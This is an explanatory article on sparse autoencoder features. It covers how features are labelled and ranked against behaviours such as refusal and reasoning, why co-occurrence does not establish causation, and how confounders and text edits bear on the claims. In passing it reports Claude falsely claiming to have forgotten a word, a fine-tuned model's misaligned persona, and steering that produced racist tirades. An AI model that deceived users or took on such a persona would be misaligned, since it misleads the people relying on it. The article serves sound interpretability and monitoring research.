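# Linking sparse autoencoder features to behaviours: co-occurrence and causal roles

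## What it means for a feature to cause a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that breaks a language model's internal activity into simpler parts. At any moment, that activity is a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Many features have a recognisable subject. For example, one is active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on mistakes in computer code.

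Researchers use SAEs to look for the internal sources of behaviours such as refusing a request, reasoning step by step or making a false statement. They usually start by finding features that are active when the behaviour occurs, then often say that such a feature is "for" the behaviour. This is a causal claim, so whether it is true depends on how the feature affects the rest of the model, which its activity alone does not show.

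### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. The numbers in the residual stream, or inside a layer, are the model's activations, and an SAE is attached to one specific set of them. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) attached SAEs to the 512 neurons of a tiny one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), from the same group at Anthropic, attached SAEs to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models.

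A dictionary is useful because the model's individual neurons are poor units to study. One neuron in the tiny model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The likely explanation, known as superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. The dictionary therefore usually has far more entries than the activation vector has numbers.

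Write $x$ for the activations at one token. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for every feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned vector and $b_i$ a learned constant. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a feature is either off or active to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original activations from the active features:

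$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the model's activations when it is active; $c$ is another learned constant. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the following quantity, averaged over many tokens:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activity that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is a sparsity penalty, which makes every active feature cost something, and $\lambda$ sets how much. (Multiplying by the length of $d_i$ stops the SAE from dodging the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions.)

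The three SAE dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The remaining variance, up to 35%, may be relevant to a given behaviour. Removing a feature by replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction also removes this unexplained part, so either change could affect the behaviour. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing two reconstructions, one with the feature and one without.

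The formula used to train a sparse autoencoder contains no term for what the model goes on to write. Bricken and colleagues pointed out that features could in theory reflect structure in the training data alone, with no relevance to how the network functions. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) divide a feature into two halves: the encoder determines when it switches on, and the decoder determines what it adds to the residual stream. They say either half can be meaningful without the other.

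### Where a feature's label comes from

A trained SAE's features have only numbers, so people have to name them. Researchers usually run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages on which a feature is most active, and have a person or a language model summarise what those passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues displayed examples from the top 20 passages for each feature. For a few features, they also had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade around a thousand activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description fits cleanly). The descriptions fitted strong activations well but weak ones less well.

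Bricken and colleagues could test a feature for Arabic script more strictly, because a computer can recognise the script from its character codes. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The feature was inactive on some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature was active.

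Numbers like these show that a label describes the text well but, as Liu and Deng observe, not what would change in the model if the feature were off. Both Anthropic teams therefore added a second check, now called steering, in which they forced the feature to a chosen value while the model ran and looked at what it wrote. The clearest case is the code-error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on a misspelt variable name in Python, C and Scheme, and on division by zero, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Templeton and colleagues said that this showed only a response to bugs. They then forced the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, and the model invented an error message. When they forced it strongly negative on faulty code, the model gave the output that the code would have produced without the bug.

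That is good evidence that the feature can affect the output, but weaker evidence about what it does on ordinary text, which never drives it to three times its maximum. The same team forced a feature related to hatred and slurs to twenty times its maximum, and the model produced racist tirades. They warned that this did not mean the model would say such things when operating normally.

### Turning a behaviour into a number

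Relating a feature to a behaviour requires a way to measure the behaviour. One option is to let the model write a full answer and have someone grade the transcript. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as its running example. Each prompt gets a 1 if the model refuses and a 0 if it complies, and the average is the refusal rate.

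The other option is to stop at one point in the text and compare two possible continuations. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, and compared "Sacramento" (correct) with "Albany". A model assigns every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

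$$\mathrm{logit}(a) - \mathrm{logit}(b) = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}$$

This measure detects shifts too small to change the answer, which grading the answer would not detect. It is also narrow, and its results depend on the comparison token. With other comparison tokens, the same method sometimes found features loosely related to trivia or geography, which the researchers suspected were guiding the model towards naming a city at all.

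### Four ways to be active at the right time

Suppose a feature is active on most of the prompts that a model refuses. People usually hope to explain this by mediation, in which something in the request activates the feature, later layers respond to its decoder direction, and this makes refusal more likely. Three other explanations fit the same observation.

The feature may respond to a cue, meaning a word, phrase or style that tends to accompany the behaviour but is not the behaviour itself. Worked solutions often contain "therefore", so a feature for "therefore" will look like a reasoning feature. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) finds that many supposed reasoning features are better explained as responses to cues. It argues that this is likely because a recurring cue adds little to the SAE's sparsity penalty, while the penalty tends to suppress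 the rest of a behaviour that the model spreads over many directions.

A feature can cause a behaviour even if it represents something that only correlates with the concept we label it with. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether a refusal comes from a concept of toxicity or from something that correlates with toxicity, such as the mention of particular demographic groups. If the model refuses because of the mention, then a feature for the mention mediates the refusal, and only the label "toxicity" would be wrong. The mistake would show when the model refused a harmless request that named one of those groups.

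A common cause can make a feature and a behaviour rise and fall together even though neither affects the other, and this is harder to spot. For example, Joshi and colleagues describe activations that predict refusal accurately because earlier layers encode another concept that affects both.

Finally, the behaviour may activate the feature. A model's own output becomes part of its context (the text it has read or written so far), so once an answer has opened with an apology, features for apologies and refusals will be active on the tokens that follow. Examining features before the behaviour starts helps exclude this possibility. When Claude falsely claimed to have forgotten a word, Templeton and colleagues looked at the features active immediately before its answer began. But a common cause also acts before the answer begins, so this check cannot exclude one.

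A common cause can produce a large association between a feature and a behaviour. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts are dangerous requests and half are ordinary questions. On dangerous requests, the feature is active 90% of the time and the model refuses 80% of the time. On ordinary questions, the figures are 10% and 20%. Within each type, the model is equally likely to refuse whether or not the feature is active. Across all 1,000 prompts, however, it refuses 74% of the time when the feature is active and 26% of the time when it is inactive.

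| Prompts | Feature | Number | Refused | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | active | 450 | 360 | 80% |
| Dangerous | inactive | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Ordinary | active | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Ordinary | inactive | 450 | 90 | 20% |
| All | active | 500 | 370 | 74% |
| All | inactive | 500 | 130 | 26% |

Over the whole set, the model refuses 74% of the time when the feature is active and 26% of the time when it is not. The feature has no effect on refusal, so switching it off everywhere would leave the overall refusal rate at 50%. If the feature caused the gap, the rate would drop to 26%.

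More data would not help, since a million prompts would only confirm the 74 and the 26 to more decimal places. Comparing like with like does help: within the dangerous requests the gap is zero. That requires knowing which property separates the prompts, however, and in a real model the property might be one that nobody has thought to label. (The feature is still a usable warning light. It predicts refusal far better than a coin toss, and for some purposes that is enough.)

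### Five claims of rising strength

"This feature is linked to refusal" can mean any of the following:

1. The feature is active when the behaviour occurs.
2. The feature's activity predicts the behaviour.
3. Changing the feature can change the behaviour.
4. On these inputs, the behaviour depended on the feature.
5. The dependence holds across contexts, and is specific to this behaviour.

Joshi and colleagues sort such claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals (what would have happened on this very input). Evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not establish a stronger one. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates",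 which people often use loosely, so the count is better evidence of imprecise wording than of wrong results.

Being active during a behaviour is weak evidence that a feature causes it. A feature that is active on every token is active during every refusal, so knowing that it is active does not help predict refusal. How strongly a feature activates is also a poor guide to its importance. In the Kobe Bryant example, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal mattered most. The feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, ranked 70th by activity but was among the five whose removal mattered most.

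A feature predicts a behaviour if its activity differs between examples with and without that behaviour, as the refusal feature's clearly does in the table. Researchers in this field have long distinguished predicting a behaviour from causing it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an earlier method, amnesic probing, in which researchers find information that a simple classifier can extract from a model's activations, delete it, and check whether the model does worse. The classifier's performance did not reliably indicate how much the model needed the information.

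The first test that the feature in the table would fail is to change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. A feature is sufficient for a behaviour, under the conditions of the test, if forcing it on produces the behaviour, and necessary if the behaviour would not have occurred without the feature's activity. Neither implies the other, though people confuse them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows why with a toy circuit in which a component C depends on A and B. If C needs only one of them, restoring A repairs a broken circuit, but disabling A in a working circuit changes nothing because B still works. If C needs both, disabling A breaks the circuit, but restoring A alone does not repair it. Real models contain both arrangements. Some components stay idle until researchers disable another one, then take over much of its work, about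 70% in one study the paper cites.

A feature can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) illustrates this with GPT-2 small, a model of 124 million parameters, on the task of finishing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". On average the correct name led the wrong one by 3.73 logits, which makes it about 40 times as probable. Setting a feature tied to one name to zero (an ablation) reduced this lead by about 0.7 logits, roughly halving that ratio. Such features had little effect on accuracy, however, as the model still got 98% of the prompts right with fifteen of them ablated at once. This is one researcher's study of an old, small model on one task, so the figures should not be applied to larger systems, but the pattern is what backup routes would produce.

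Dependence comes in degrees, and mediation is the way to measure them. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect of a component $z$ on a measurement $m$, for an input $x$, as

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \mathrm{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $z_1$ is the value the component takes naturally and "do" means that the experimenter sets it by hand to $z_2$. To take invented numbers, say a model refuses a dangerous request 95% of the time and a harmless version of it 5% of the time. Now run the dangerous request while holding the feature at the value it has on the harmless one. If refusals fall to 40%, then 55 of the 90 points of difference ran through the feature, and the other 35 took some other route. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) used this kind of split to ask how much of the effect of gendered words on a model's biased completions passed through particular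 neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens).

Even a well-measured effect may hold only for the prompts on which it was measured. Hoang and colleagues removed the same feature in many different contexts in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and recorded how the logits changed each time. The changes rarely had a consistent direction. For some features this is expected, because removing a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the text will affect a different word in every context. Munigety's finding is more troubling. When the prompt wording changed, features still responded to the same names but had considerably less effect on the answer, a difference that the activations alone would not have revealed.

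Specificity has two meanings in this literature. Templeton and colleagues use it to mean that when a feature is active, the concept in its label is reliably present in the text. In a causal claim, it means that changing the feature changes the target behaviour and leaves others mostly unchanged. An ablation that left a model unable to form sentences would also bring its refusal rate to zero, but the ablated feature would not be specific to refusal in this causal sense.

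Claims about groups of features also need their own test. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) points out that the decoder adds features linearly but the layers after it do not, so the effects of two features can reinforce or suppress each other. If ablating either of two features alone changes nothing, the reason may be that the remaining feature is enough to produce the behaviour.

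## Ranking features by how often they appear with a behaviour

To find features linked to a behaviour, researchers usually start with two collections of text, one in which the model shows the behaviour and one in which it does not. They then rank the SAE's features by how much their activation differs between the two, a method called contrastive ranking. This method doesn't change the model or the text, so it can only support the weaker claims that a feature is active during the behaviour or that its activity predicts the behaviour.

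### From transcripts to one number per feature

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* follows the usual procedure. The researchers used 1,000 passages of written-out reasoning as positive examples and 1,000 passages of general web text as negative ones. They cut each passage to 64 tokens and ran it through a model with an SAE attached. They then reduced each feature's activations on a passage to one number, scored each feature by how much those numbers differed between the two sets, and kept the 100 highest-scoring features.

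A score reflects every difference between the two sets of examples, so the ranking depends heavily on which examples are chosen. Reasoning passages differ from web text in subject, vocabulary and layout as well as in reasoning. The same researchers repeated their ranking using reasoning text from general questions instead of hard mathematics problems. They kept the model, SAE and formula the same, but the two top-100 lists shared only 11 to 32 features across six setups.

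The next choice is how to combine a feature's activations across tokens into one number. In an invented answer of 100 tokens, a feature for the word "sorry" has an activation of 8 on one token near the start and 0 elsewhere, while a feature for formal tone has an activation of 1 on every token.

| Number kept for each example | "Sorry" feature | Formal-tone feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 8 | 1 |
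| Mean | 0.08 | 1 |
| Final token | 0 | 1 |
| Whether it fired at all | 1 | 1 |
| Share of tokens on which it fired | 1% | 100% |

Ranking features by their maximum activation in a transcript favours brief, strong activity. This suits behaviours that happen at one moment, but it also ranks features for single words highly. Using the mean instead favours activity that lasts, and in a long transcript it can miss a feature that is active only in the one sentence that matters.

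Scoring features at the final token makes sense when the model's answer is a single word, because the model predicts the answer there, but it misses features that act earlier. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined features on short tasks such as naming a country's language. In about a third of the cases they examined in GPT-2 and two Gemma 2 models, removing the feature had a noticeable estimated effect on the answer, although a score read at the final token implied almost no effect. Almost none of these features ever fired at the final token.

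### The scores

The activation of feature $i$ on example $x$ is $a_i(x)$, and its averages over the positive and negative examples are $\bar a_i^{+}$ and $\bar a_i^{-}$. The simplest score is the mean difference, $\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}$. Because features have different scales, a feature whose activations reach 50 will tend to outrank one whose activations reach 2, even if the second separates the examples better.

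Cohen's d deals with this by dividing by $s_i$, the feature's standard deviation within the two sets (pooled):

$$d_i = \frac{\bar a_i^{+} - \bar a_i^{-}}{s_i}$$

By convention, a d of 0.8 is a large effect. In the main experiments on reasoning, the top 100 features had average d values between 0.68 and 1.04. But the standard deviation poorly summarises a feature that is zero on most examples. Suppose a feature fires in 5 of 100 positive examples, always at the same strength, and never in a negative one. Every example it fires on is positive, but its d is only 0.32.

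ROC-AUC is the probability that a random positive example has a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counted as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_i = P(a_i^{+} > a_i^{-}) + \tfrac12 P(a_i^{+} = a_i^{-})$$

A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The score depends only on the order of the activations, so their scale and the size of any outliers don't affect it. The rare feature scores poorly here too, at 0.525, because it is inactive on 95 of the positive examples, which therefore tie with every negative example.

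It does much better on the firing-frequency ratio, which uses only the shares of positive and negative examples in which a feature fired, $p_i^{+}$ and $p_i^{-}$:

$$\frac{p_i^{+} + \epsilon}{p_i^{-} + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ (0.01 in the reasoning study) prevents division by zero. The rare feature gets a ratio of 6. But if it had fired in two negative examples, the ratio would have been 2, so a couple of transcripts can determine a rare feature's rank.

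Some behaviours come in degrees, such as an answer's accuracy on a scale from 0 to 10. Researchers can then use the correlation between the feature's value and the grade $y$:

$$r_i = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(a_i, y)}{\sigma_{a_i}\,\sigma_y}$$

CorrSteer, a method for steering models, picks its features by correlation. This requires no cut-off between good and bad answers, but correlation measures only linear relationships, and a few extreme activations can dominate it.

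All these formulas treat each feature separately. A sparse probe is a single predictor that uses all the features together but gives most of them a weight of zero. The version in Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, is a standard one, with $y_j = 1$ for positive examples and $-1$ for negative ones:

$$\min_{\beta_0,\,\beta}\; \frac1n \sum_{j} \log\!\left(1 + e^{-y_j(\beta_0 + \beta \cdot a(x_j))}\right) + \frac1C \sum_i |\beta_i|$$

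The first term penalises wrong predictions and the second penalises weights. Researchers then rank features by $|\beta_i|$. If two features are near-duplicates, the fit may arbitrarily keep one and drop the other. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) notes that the weights are biased and depend on how many features are in the fit, so it ranks features by their median position across many fits.

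Another method keeps the prompts fixed and changes the model. Each feature's score is then its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before, which is a form of model diffing. OpenAI researchers used this to look for the source of a misaligned persona in a fine-tuned model. However, two models can differ in many ways unrelated to the behaviour. For example, *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the responses of different models, and the differences it found between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and a Qwen3 model included GPT-OSS-120B's more frequent use of tables and some corrupted characters in its responses.

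### ReasonScore: ranking against a list of words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, designed a score specifically for reasoning. They studied an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long chains of thought before answering. They labelled individual tokens rather than whole passages, using certain words as signs of reasoning.

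To find the words, they compared R1's thinking with reference solutions to the same problems. They listed the words that R1 used much more often, dropped those that are common in books anyway, and chose ten by hand. They were looking for words of doubt and reconsideration, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively". A token counts as positive if it falls in a window that runs from two tokens before one of the ten words to three tokens after it. The score is

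$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+}}\,H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-}}$$

where $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average activation inside the windows and $\mu_i^{-}$ its average outside them. Each fraction is the feature's share of all feature activity. The factor $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words:

$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_{r} p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$$

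Here $p_i(r)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls around word $r$. $H_i$ ranges from 1 for a feature that is equally active around all ten words to 0 for one that is active around a single word, in which case the first term is zero. Galichin and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7, so the first term is multiplied by 0.43 for a feature whose activity is split evenly between two words.

They computed the score on 10 million tokens, kept the top 200 of 65,536 features, and read examples for each. They judged that 46 of these showed uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

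The score defines reasoning by its cues, so a feature for hesitant wording in general would score very well even if it had nothing to do with working out the answer. The factor $H_i$ doesn't prevent this, because it only removes features for a single word.

The researchers have some evidence against the simplest version of this worry. They trained an SAE on the base model (the model before reasoning training) and found a close match for none of the 46 features. When they trained the SAE further on text from R1, still using the base model, they found matches for only 4%. With both the reasoning model and that text, the figure was 51% or 60%, depending on which they introduced first. So it seems that not just any model would have these features when given R1's text. However, training a model to write in a new style may also give it features for producing that style, and this comparison cannot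 separate those from features for reasoning.

### Which of two features is better?

Suppose feature A fires in 60 of 100 transcripts that contain a behaviour and in 5 of 100 that do not, while feature B fires in 95 of 100 and 50 of 100. On the transcripts where each feature fires, A has an average activation of 2 and B has an average of 5. The mean difference uses these activations, but the other scores below use only whether the feature fired.

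| Score | A | B | Higher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in firing rate | 0.55 | 0.45 | A |
| Cohen's d | 1.44 | 1.16 | A |
| ROC-AUC | 0.775 | 0.725 | A |
| Frequency ratio ($\epsilon$ = 0.01) | 10.2 | 1.9 | A |
| Correlation | 0.59 | 0.50 | A |
| Mean difference in activation | 1.1 | 2.25 | B |
| Share of positive transcripts caught | 60% | 95% | B |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.78 | B |

F1 combines the share of positive transcripts that a feature fires on (recall) with the share of its firings that are on positive transcripts (precision). B gets a higher F1 because it misses few positive transcripts, and its 50 false alarms lower the score only slightly in an evenly split test set.

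Cohen's d, ROC-AUC and the frequency ratio tend to pick out similar features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* compared the top-100 lists from these three scores in one setup and found substantial overlap. Changing the formula affected the lists much less there than changing the examples did.

Real transcripts are rarely split evenly, though. If a behaviour occurs in a share $\pi$ of them, the chance that it is present when a feature fires is

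$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{fired}) = \frac{\pi p^{+}}{\pi p^{+} + (1-\pi)\,p^{-}}$$

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 100 out of 10,000 transcripts. Feature A fires on 60 of those 100 and on 495 of the other 9,900, so about 11% of the transcripts it fires on contain the behaviour. Feature B fires on 95 of the 100 and on 4,950 of the others, so for B the figure is about 2%. Anyone using B to flag transcripts for review would have to read about half of all 10,000.

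Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use a version of F1 that allows for this. They needed to compare labels that were common in their data with labels that were rare, so they rescaled the false alarms to match a chosen base rate $\pi_0$:

$$F_1^{c} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + w\,FP + FN}, \qquad w = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of correct firings, false alarms and misses. In the A and B example, with $\pi = 0.5$ and $\pi_0 = 0.01$, each false alarm counts 99 times. A then scores 0.18 and B scores 0.04, the reverse of their order under ordinary F1.

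### Chance findings

A p-value below 0.01 means that a feature unrelated to the behaviour would show a difference this large less than 1% of the time. Each SAE for Gemma 3 in the reasoning study had 16,384 features. If none of them were related to the behaviour, about 164 would still pass this threshold by chance, enough to fill a top-100 list.

The reasoning study applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.0000006. It also required a Cohen's d of at least 0.3 and a ROC-AUC of at least 0.6. Its top features are therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

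Bonferroni can also discard real associations. A less strict approach limits the expected share of false findings in the final list. Enkhbayar did this for Pythia-70M, a very small model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method takes the 512 most active features and gives each one a synthetic twin, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but is generated without using the labels. It then fits a sparse probe to all 1,024, and a feature passes only if its weight exceeds its twin's by a wide enough margin. With a target of 10% false findings, 129 features passed.

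Enkhbayar's conclusion that the remaining 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, because a feature can also fail when it overlaps with another one or when there is too little data. Passing shows only that a feature helps to predict the label. The guarantee also relies on treating activations as normally distributed, which is doubtful because they are never negative and often exactly zero.

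A simpler safeguard is to rank features on one part of the data and test them on another. Of the 164 features that passed by chance, fewer than two on average would pass the same test again. Fresh data also gives a fairer estimate of how large an association is, since luck tends to inflate the scores of top-ranked features.

### Topic, length and style

Testing on held-out data does not rule out a confounder, because the held-out data normally contains the same confounder. If every deceptive transcript in a collection is about finance and most of the honest ones are not, a feature for finance can pass a significance test on the held-out transcripts too.

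Length is easier to overlook. A feature that fires at random, with the same small chance on every token, will appear in more of the positive transcripts if they are longer. If it fires at least once in half of the negative transcripts, it will do so in 95% of positive transcripts that are about 4.3 times as long. Length alone could therefore explain B's figures. To explain A's figures in the same way, the positive transcripts would have to be about 18 times as long. Cutting every example to the same number of tokens, as the reasoning study did, removes this problem.

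Matched pairs are the best way to control for topic. Researchers can give the model the same prompt many times, pair an answer that shows the behaviour with one that does not, and score each feature by the difference within each pair. The answers may still differ in style, however. Galichin and colleagues built their word list by comparing solutions to the same problems, and the list largely reflected a difference in style.

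Guo and colleagues went further and compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length in tokens. When they pooled all the prompts for a task, differences in answer and length typically accounted for most of a probe's weight.

When matching is impractical, a regression can adjust for the confounder. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) selects predictive features while conditioning on properties the researcher must specify.

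### Robots that fail

*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) relies on observation alone, and confounding is a real problem in it. The study used OpenVLA-7B, a model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. The model attempted ten household tasks in a simulator, each from 50 starting positions. Of the 500 attempts, 51.6% succeeded, and the rest ran out of time after 520 steps. Success rates ranged from 12% for putting two moka pots on a stove to 80% for putting a book in a desk caddy.

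Researchers attached an SAE with 2,048 features to the model's earliest layer and averaged the activations over the image. They then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the features' average activity over the last 40 steps. The classifier's ROC-AUC was 0.81 on 95 held-out attempts.

The length of an attempt could easily have made the classifier look accurate, because successful attempts end early and nearly all those still running after a while are failures. Rogers and colleagues therefore compared the classifier at each step with a rule that always guesses the more common outcome. The classifier did better than this rule in the early and middle steps, when a warning would be useful.

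They also checked whether the warnings came in time. They restored saved moments from failed attempts and reran the model several times from each to find the point after which it almost never recovered. Using only moments before that point, the classifier had a ROC-AUC of 0.71 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.79). At a low alarm threshold, it caught 88% of failures in time but raised an alarm in 64% of successful attempts. At a high threshold, it caught only 33% of failures in time and raised an alarm in 14% of successful attempts.

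To rank individual features, the researchers found each feature's highest 40-step average activation in every attempt, took the 30 attempts where this was largest, and counted how many succeeded. The count was 28 for feature 1578 and only one for feature 480, whose 29 failures came from four different tasks. When feature 480 was strongly active, the robot was usually almost motionless near the object it was supposed to pick up.

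They then had a vision-language model describe clips in which a feature's activity rose sharply, and tested whether the descriptions could identify other clips where the feature was active. The average ROC-AUC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 for descriptions shuffled between features. Individual descriptions were less reliable, and the one for feature 850 did worse than chance.

Task is a serious confounder in this ranking. For three of the four top failure features, including 850, all of the top 30 attempts came from the moka-pot task, which fails 88% of the time. A feature that only detected two moka pots would therefore look like a failure feature. If such a feature ranked that task's 50 attempts at random, an average of 3.6 of its top 30 would succeed, and about 3% of the time at most one would. Each of the three features had one success in its top 30, which is not very surprising in a dictionary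 of 2,048 features.

The link between feature 480 and failure is harder to dismiss, because the failures in which it is active span several tasks. But a stuck robot receives nearly the same image at every step, so the failure may keep the feature active.

The study supports the second of the five claims, that activity predicts the behaviour. The support is good for the classifier, which Rogers and colleagues tested on held-out attempts. It is weaker for single features, because their success rates come from the same attempts used to rank them. The researchers did not change any features, and they describe the features as markers of success or failure rather than causes.

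### What a ranking is good for

A feature that only predicts a behaviour can still be used for monitoring, for example to decide which robot to stop, as long as it keeps predicting the behaviour in deployment. Such a monitor may not need an SAE. In the robot study, a classifier that used the raw activations had a ROC-AUC of 0.80, almost the same as one that used the features. The main advantage of the features is that people can try to work out what the monitor is responding to.

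The best argument for ranking as a research method is that it covers the whole dictionary with very little compute. It needs only one pass of the text through the model. Because it doesn't require a guess about how the behaviour arises, it can find features that nobody would have thought to test. Removing 16,384 features one at a time on 1,000 prompts would take more than 16 million runs, so researchers can use a ranking to choose a shortlist of features to test this way.

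There is good evidence that such shortlists are much better than random ones. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test on two small Pythia models. For each feature, the researchers found the next token that was most over-represented when the feature was active, then selected the features with the strongest associations. They removed these features while running the models on separate text. For 45% of the selected features, removal harmed predictions of the associated token clearly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar levels of activity.

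Features strongly associated with the behaviour were far more likely to have a specific causal effect, but more than half of the selected features still failed the test. This was a favourable case because predicting one particular token is about the simplest behaviour a model has, while deception and reasoning come with many more cues.

More observation cannot close this gap completely. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general, scores like these do not determine what an intervention will do. In their example, two quantities inside a model always have the same value, but the output depends only on the second. The first therefore predicts the output perfectly, even though changing it has no effect on the output.

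They also found a real case in Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak" to complete. Removing the feature that an observational score ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their results, so it shows that a ranking can be this misleading but not how often this happens.

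## Editing the text to find out what a feature responds to

Contrastive ranking does not easily separate a behaviour from its cues, because the two usually occur in the same examples. Researchers can separate them by editing the text. They add a cue to a passage without the behaviour, or reword a passage with the behaviour to remove the cue, then check whether the feature's activation changes.

An edit like this is an experiment, so it can show what causes a feature to switch on, which is a test of the feature's encoder. It doesn't test the decoder or show that the feature affects what the model writes, because the new words also change many other features, any of which could be responsible for a change in the output.

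### Separating reasoning from its wording

A ranking for reasoning compares worked solutions with web text, but these are only two of four possible combinations:

| | Wording typical of reasoning | Other wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Worked solutions | Reworded solutions |
| No reasoning | Web text with typical words added | Web text |

A feature for reasoning should be active on worked solutions and inactive on web text, whether or not the cue is present. A feature for the cue should be active on either kind of text only when it contains the cue. The two features look the same on the texts used for the ranking, so researchers need solutions without the cue and web text with it to tell them apart.

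*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* tests both. The researchers started from the top 100 features in each of 22 setups, which differed in model, layer, reasoning examples or ranking formula. They ranked features by Cohen's d in 20 setups, by ROC-AUC in one and by the firing-frequency ratio in one. The main results cover 14 setups, using two Gemma 3 models and the version of DeepSeek-R1 that Galichin and colleagues studied.

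Under their strict definition, a genuine reasoning feature must be active on reasoning about many subjects and much less active on other text. It must stay off when other text merely contains phrases common in reasoning, and its activation must not change much when the reasoning is reworded. A feature for one kind of step, such as division, would not qualify, even if the model relied on it to solve division problems.

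### Adding words to ordinary text

For each feature, the researchers listed the words and short phrases on which it was most active in the reasoning examples. They inserted a few of these, usually three words, into 64-token passages of web text. They tried eight insertion methods, such as putting the words at the start, scattering them through the passage or inserting whole two-word phrases. They compared the feature's highest activation in 500 edited passages with its highest activation in 500 unedited ones. They classified the feature by the largest Cohen's d from any of the eight methods.

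| Class | Cohen's d | Average share of features | Range over 14 setups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 44% | 23% to 66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6% to 16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14% to 25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | 26% | 10% to 55% |

The paper reports that between 45% and 90% of features responded at least weakly, but "weakly" includes some very small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random edited passage activated the feature more strongly than a random unedited one 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At a d of 0.8, the figure would be 71%, so being classed as token-driven is much better evidence that a feature responds to particular words.

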